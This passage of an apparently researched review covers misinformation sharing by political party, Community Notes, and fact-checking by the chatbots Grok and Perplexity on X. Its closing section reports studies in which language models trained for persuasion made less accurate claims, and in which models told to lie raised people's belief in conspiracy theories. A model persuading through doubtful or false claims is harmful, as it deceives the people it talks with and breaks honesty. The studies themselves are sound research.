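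The team found the same association between conservatism and sharing low-quality content in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which covered Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments. In one survey experiment across 16 countries, conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19. The result may not hold in other periods, or for the average conservative or liberal, because people who post election hashtags are unusual. It also doesn't show that conservatives are psychologically more inclined to share falsehoods. Reason reports that the team acknowledges conservatives may have seen more falsehoods, because conservative elites were sharing more at the time.

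### What Community Notes flag

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. They argued that the professionals were biased against Republicans. If the earlier partisan difference came from that bias, it should disappear when users do the checking. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested this in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*.

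Users on X can mark a post as potentially misleading and write a note explaining why, which other users then rate as helpful or not. X's "bridging algorithm" estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. A note with enthusiastic support from 100 Democrats and none from Republicans will usually fail, while one with moderate support from both can succeed. X shows the selected notes under the posts they explain.

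The team analysed 218,382 English-language notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024 on posts by users whose party it could infer. It inferred party from the elite accounts each user followed and from a second method based on social connections. Where these disagreed or one was unavailable, it used a language model's reading of the user's tweets. About 60% of the notes were on Republicans' posts. Raters found 10.4% of these helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. Republicans' posts therefore received 13,658 helpful notes, 2.3 times the 5,911 on Democrats' posts.

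Republicans' share of the flagged posts was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%). The overall ratio falls to 1.7 when the team infers party only from the elite accounts that people follow, and to 2.1 when it uses only the other social-connection method.

The team collected 474,394 random English tweets containing the word "the" and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Musk's takeover, so posting volume doesn't seem to explain why Republicans get more notes. If more Democrats write notes, that could explain the imbalance in proposed notes, but the bridging algorithm should then reduce it, because notes also need support from the other side. Instead, the imbalance grew, with Republicans receiving 60% of proposed notes and 70% of helpful ones.

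Professional fact-checkers did not choose the posts or write the verdicts, and Democrats could not get a note approved by themselves, which answers the part of the charge about who does the judging. In the Wolfson College, Oxford, report on the study, Mosleh says the result undercuts the reason Musk and Zuckerberg gave for dropping fact-checkers.

A remaining objection is that posts with helpful notes are not a representative sample of misleading posts. The bridging rule stops one side from imposing notes on the other, but it also lets either side block notes on its own posts. If Democrats defended misleading posts from their own side more stubbornly than Republicans did, notes on Democrats' posts would fail more often even if they were just as accurate. Their lower success rate of 6.8% might reflect this or weaker notes. The study used cross-party agreement to measure whether a post was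 misleading, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other researchers have found that Community Notes works poorly on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, attribute this to the system's design. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, most notes never get a verdict. Many attract too few ratings, and the algorithm holds back others because early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of notes, likewise concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising posts.

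DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a 2026 rumour that one update of the vote count had included no ballots for the candidate Spencer Pratt. Public data quickly refuted it, as did a prosecutor aligned with Trump's movement, but no Community Notes appeared. Notes could be missing from false posts by either party, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 2.3.

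### Misinformation and harmful language

Community Notes deal only with whether a post is misleading, and platforms usually have separate rules for insults and hate speech. Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges*, asked whether the two problems occur together. They collected 8.7 million posts from 6,832 Twitter users and used automated classifiers to score each post for harmful language, which includes insults, threats and attacks on groups. About 200,000 posts linked to a rated news site.

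Posts that linked to lower-quality sites contained more harmful language, with a standardised coefficient of 0.10. Users who shared lower-quality news also used more harmful language overall (0.13), even in posts unrelated to news. The 10,672 false headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact contained more harmful language than the 3,945 true ones (0.19).

These relationships are weak. A coefficient of 0.10 means that news quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in harmful language between posts. Most false headlines and low-quality posts contain no harmful language, and many accurate ones do. Platforms therefore cannot rely on harmful language to detect falsehoods, and the team advises against teaching people to treat it as a warning sign.

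Users who share many low-quality links are also slightly more likely to use language that breaks the rules on abuse. This matters for the study of suspensions, because such a user's suspension may have nothing to do with misinformation.

### Engagement on seven platforms

Almost all of this evidence comes from Twitter, where the audience, the algorithm and the rules may affect what spreads. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, and counted likes and reshares as engagement. They measured quality with expert ratings of 11,520 sites and used the language model GPT-4o to rate each site's political slant.

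The average quality of news was lower on platforms where the news leaned further right, with a correlation of −0.93, though across only seven platforms. Conservative news got more engagement on platforms where most news was conservative, such as Truth Social, Gab and GETTR, and liberal news got more on left-leaning ones, such as Bluesky and Mastodon. On average across the platforms, neither side had an advantage. This suggests that the advantage depends on the platform, whereas earlier studies of Twitter and Facebook had suggested that conservative content gets more engagement on social media in general.

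On all seven platforms, a user's posts linking to lower-quality news sites got more engagement than the same user's posts linking to higher-quality ones. Across the platforms combined, links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the highest-quality sites.

Mosleh and his co-authors compared posts by the same user, so follower numbers and a talent for catchy posts cannot explain their result. For example, a popular account might post 90 low-quality links averaging 107 likes and 10 high-quality links averaging 100, while a much smaller account posts 90 high-quality links averaging 10 likes and 10 low-quality links averaging 10.7. If we pool all the posts, low-quality links average 97 likes and high-quality links 19, a fivefold difference that mostly reflects the popular account's larger audience. Within each account, low-quality links get only 7% more likes.

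Engagement could still differ between one user's posts for reasons other than news quality. For example, someone might link to low-quality sites mainly during a scandal, when any post would attract attention. The method is also of little use for studying people who only share news of one quality, because they have no posts of different quality to compare.

Ranking algorithms probably don't fully explain the pattern, since it was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as for engagement. The team suggests that users may prefer novel, negative or moralising stories.

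However, much of the difference seems to come from low engagement with a few famous outlets, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, rather than from unusually popular hoax sites. Paywalls don't explain the low engagement. Perhaps readers have already seen these outlets' stories elsewhere, but the study did not test this. High-quality news was also far more common on these platforms overall and received more total engagement. The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube because they don't give researchers comparable data on individual users' posts, so we don't know whether the pattern holds on those platforms, where many more people get their news.

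## Fact-checks and persuasion by language models, 2025 and 2026

Since March 2025, X users who doubt a post have been able to reply to it, tag Grok and ask "is this true?" instead of waiting for other users to agree on a Community Note. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers publicly under the request. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes answers to questions. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar bot on X. An LLM fact-check is a language model's reply judging whether a claim or post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied who uses the two bots to check posts, how accurate their fact-checks are, and whether people believe them.

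### Who asks, and about whose posts

The team collected English-language fact-checking requests to either bot between February and September 2025. It found 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. Other sources give different counts because the team has revised the paper several times. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* gives almost 1.4 million and appears to use the first version, posted in December 2025. The fifth version, from September 2026, has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and two more authors, Hause Lin and Gordon Pennycook. According to *Fact-check?*, a separate study of Grok requests by Wack and Warren (2026), the fifth version counts 1,555,275 requests. By any of these counts, users sent more than 5,000 requests a day.

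Most requests concern politics, economics and current events. Some are jokes or attempts to mock the person who posted. Renault's team excluded about 5% of the answers as humorous. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and it coded 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. The totals therefore overstate sincere demand by an uncertain amount.

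People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite is true for Perplexity. But members of both parties are more likely to ask about Republicans' posts than Democrats' posts, and both bots rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often. Professional fact-checkers, lay panels and Community Notes had already produced the same partisan asymmetry. Grok's result is notable because Musk, whose company makes Grok, has criticized professional fact-checkers.

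The bots' verdicts are not fully independent of news reports and fact-checkers' articles, however, because language models learn from online text that includes both. The bots may therefore reproduce any bias in those sources. Users also choose which posts to ask about, and their choices could skew the comparison between the parties, just as PolitiFact's choice of statements could.

Users query true posts about as often as false ones. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated as true 51.4% of the 19,042 queried posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* introduces a public tracker of the most queried posts, based on the method of Renault's team. The article treats many requests as a sign of either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, and Wack and Warren's figure suggests that it is often the latter.

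### How often the bots are right

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. They strongly disagreed on 13.6%, with one rating the claim true and the other false. The remaining third must be milder differences, such as one bot rating a claim true and the other giving a mixed verdict.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok rated 40.0% of posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge the rest. Two raters who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on about 34% of posts and strongly disagree on about 30%. The bots agreed more often than that and strongly disagreed less often, but 52.6% agreement is still low for two services that people use to settle the same questions.

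Much of the disagreement is about when a post deserves a mixed verdict. With the milder differences excluded, the bots agreed on at most 79% of the remaining posts (52.6 ÷ 66.2). Wack and Warren found similar rates of agreement when they gave a Perplexity model several hundred posts that Grok had already rated. Among the posts it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts.

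Two bots can agree and both be wrong, so Renault's team also compared their ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity matched them 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time.

The 64% agreement rate among professional fact-checkers is the right comparison because there are no definitive ratings for these posts. Another professional would probably match their ratings about as often, so a bot that scored 64% would be performing like one more fact-checker. Grok's 54.5% therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong about the other 45.5%. A bot could also score above 64%. If two of three fact-checkers rate a post false and the third gives a mixed verdict, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a bot that answers "false" matches two of the three fact-checkers.

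With 100 posts, the margin of error on each figure is about 10 percentage points, counting each post once. Comparing all the raters on the same posts makes the test more sensitive, and the team found that both bots scored significantly below the fact-checkers. But the sample is too small to rank Perplexity above Grok on a difference of three points, or to compare results across topics. If 20 of the posts were about health, the margin for that group would be about 22 points.

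The team also tested versions of Grok through its programming interface (API). These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The setting could explain the improvement. The public bot usually answers within about a minute, often while a story is still developing, and has to interpret a short question in the middle of an argument. A researcher using the API can choose the model, write a precise question and ask it months later, when better reporting is online. We can't tell from the agreement rates alone which of these differences matters. If timing matters most, the API results overstate the accuracy of what users see on X.

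The September 2026 version of the paper has a larger test, with 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap fell from 9.5 points to 1.4 between versions, but more than half of that change comes from lower agreement between fact-checkers. The two versions are also only roughly comparable, since the later figure is for Grok-3 and the earlier one is for the public bot.

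### Old claims and breaking news

Other tests suggest that timing does matter. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Many of these narratives had circulated for months, and NewsGuard had already documented them.

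In a harder test, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began in February 2026 to ask Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing their own articles on them, so the models could not look up Full Fact's answers. The models made multiple errors, including about where war footage came from. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports similar problems with Grok in June 2025. Cameron Martel, who often co-authors papers with Mosleh, says in Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) that AI is very helpful with well-debunked conspiracy theories but that its limits have become glaring during breaking news.

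Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 language models to predict PolitiFact's six-step rating for more than 6,000 statements. This is a demanding test, because a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" is marked wrong even though it caught the falsehood. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models struggled but did better with curated evidence, even on old claims.

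People on X tend to ask Grok about a post before it displays a Community Note. Wack and Warren found that when a queried post eventually displayed a note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link, so readers often have no easy way to check the answer.

### What LLM fact-checks do to beliefs

In an early experiment, described in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false.

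That result is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of true headlines. In early 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on more than three-quarters of the posts it answered about, and about half of those verdicts were "true". The experiment still shows that fact-checks can do harm when a model handles true news badly, even if it identifies nearly all the false news.

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment on the newer bots with 1,592 Americans. LLM fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes a study by Martel and Rand in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%, though that figure does not apply directly to a bot's written replies.

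The experiment also tested whether the bot's name matters. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. This suggests that people were reacting to Grok's reputation as well as its arguments, which would also help explain why the two bots attract different users on X. If each party consults and believes its own bot, fact-checking could become partisan. But for now, both bots rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats', so Republicans who trust Grok will often be told that a post from their own side is wrong.

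*Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports a similar effect of reputation on ChatGPT's persuasiveness. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. People who saw the warning argued back more.

The evidence on whether conservatives accept AI fact-checks is mixed. CU Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes American and British experiments in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could be more effective than traditional methods at discouraging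 Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. The first study measured belief rather than sharing, and it collected its data during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, when few people had used a chatbot, so "AI" may have meant something different to its participants.

The survey by Renault's team measured how readers respond, but on X the reply also reaches the person who wrote the post. In Mosleh's debunking experiment, Twitter users retweeted lower-quality news after they were publicly corrected. A Grok reply under someone's post is also a public correction, usually requested by an opponent or a doubter. We can't tell from the survey whether the person corrected finds it less hostile because a machine wrote it, or more humiliating because a stranger requested it.

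### Community Notes after Grok

Renault and colleagues also noticed that users proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch. They suggest that people may be using language models instead of notes, but say that their data do not show a causal effect.

Indicator describes a more formal attempt by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. They used data from the three months before the launch to project Community Notes activity without Grok, then compared the projection with actual activity in the three months after the launch. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly below the projection.

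This estimate depends heavily on the projection. For example, if users had written 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 notes in the three months before the launch and 100,000 in the month after it, a straight-line projection for that last month would be 120,000. Grok would then appear to have reduced the total by 20,000 notes. But if some of the earlier rise was temporary and users would have written 105,000 notes without Grok, the reduction would be only 5,000. A temporary rise is plausible because the months before the launch included a presidential inauguration and Meta's announcement that it would adopt community notes itself.

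Contributors may also have had other reasons to leave. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that X attaches only about 10% of notes to posts, so most of their work never reaches the public. X began allowing AI programs to write notes in September 2025, which was too late to explain a fall in the spring but makes later figures harder to interpret. Indicator reports that these programs wrote about 18% of helpful notes in early January 2026, up from 11% in December, which partly hid the decline in human activity.

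Grok and Community Notes overlapped little in Wack and Warren's data. Of the 29,294 queried posts they analysed, 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok may mostly answer questions about posts that would never have received a note, or people may see Grok's answer and decide that a note is unnecessary. The sample can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it comes entirely from after the launch.

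Replacing notes with Grok would have some advantages. Grok typically replies in 59 seconds, and it can confirm that a post is true. X never displays notes that do this, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. But a displayed note appears directly under the post and needs support from raters who usually disagree. Grok's replies appear further down the thread, and nobody has to approve them. The verdicts would also change. Citing the first version of the Grok study, Glauser reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that were rated misleading in Community Notes.

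For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes and the AI programs that write them. The fact-checkers thought both could support professional work but not replace it. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but the errors on breaking news are a reasonable argument for it. In the Grok study, Mosleh and his co-authors say that adding AI fact-checks to public debate brings both promise and risks.

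### When the model is trying to persuade

Fact-checking bots reply to a question about one post, but a chatbot can also argue with someone over several messages, even for something false. Mosleh's direct evidence on how language models change beliefs comes from the survey experiment with Grok and Perplexity. His co-author David Rand and other colleagues ran the larger experiments on persuasion.

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual had smaller effects.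 These percentages are relative, so if an ordinary conversation moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would raise that to about 12.

The most persuasive models filled their arguments with information. The version in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This is probably because training for persuasion rewards a model for changing minds, whether or not its claims are true. A model can earn more reward by adding claims, including doubtful ones that the other person has no time to check.

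In late 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand and Pennycook, reported in *Nature* that conversations with a language model could change people's support for candidates during real election campaigns. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, which covers both this study and the *Science* study, notes that earlier research on political advertising had found voters hard to persuade during high-stakes campaigns.

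Rand and Pennycook also helped test directly whether truth has an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People whose model promoted the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

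Some results were more encouraging. Very large changes in belief were more common when the conversation argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Debunking a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting one had little effect on them, so the false beliefs may spread less than the belief ratings alone suggest.

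Simply instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a summary of the *Science* study, warns that training and instructions could make even modest open-source models highly persuasive. Someone who wants to mislead people could use such a model and leave out the instruction to be accurate.
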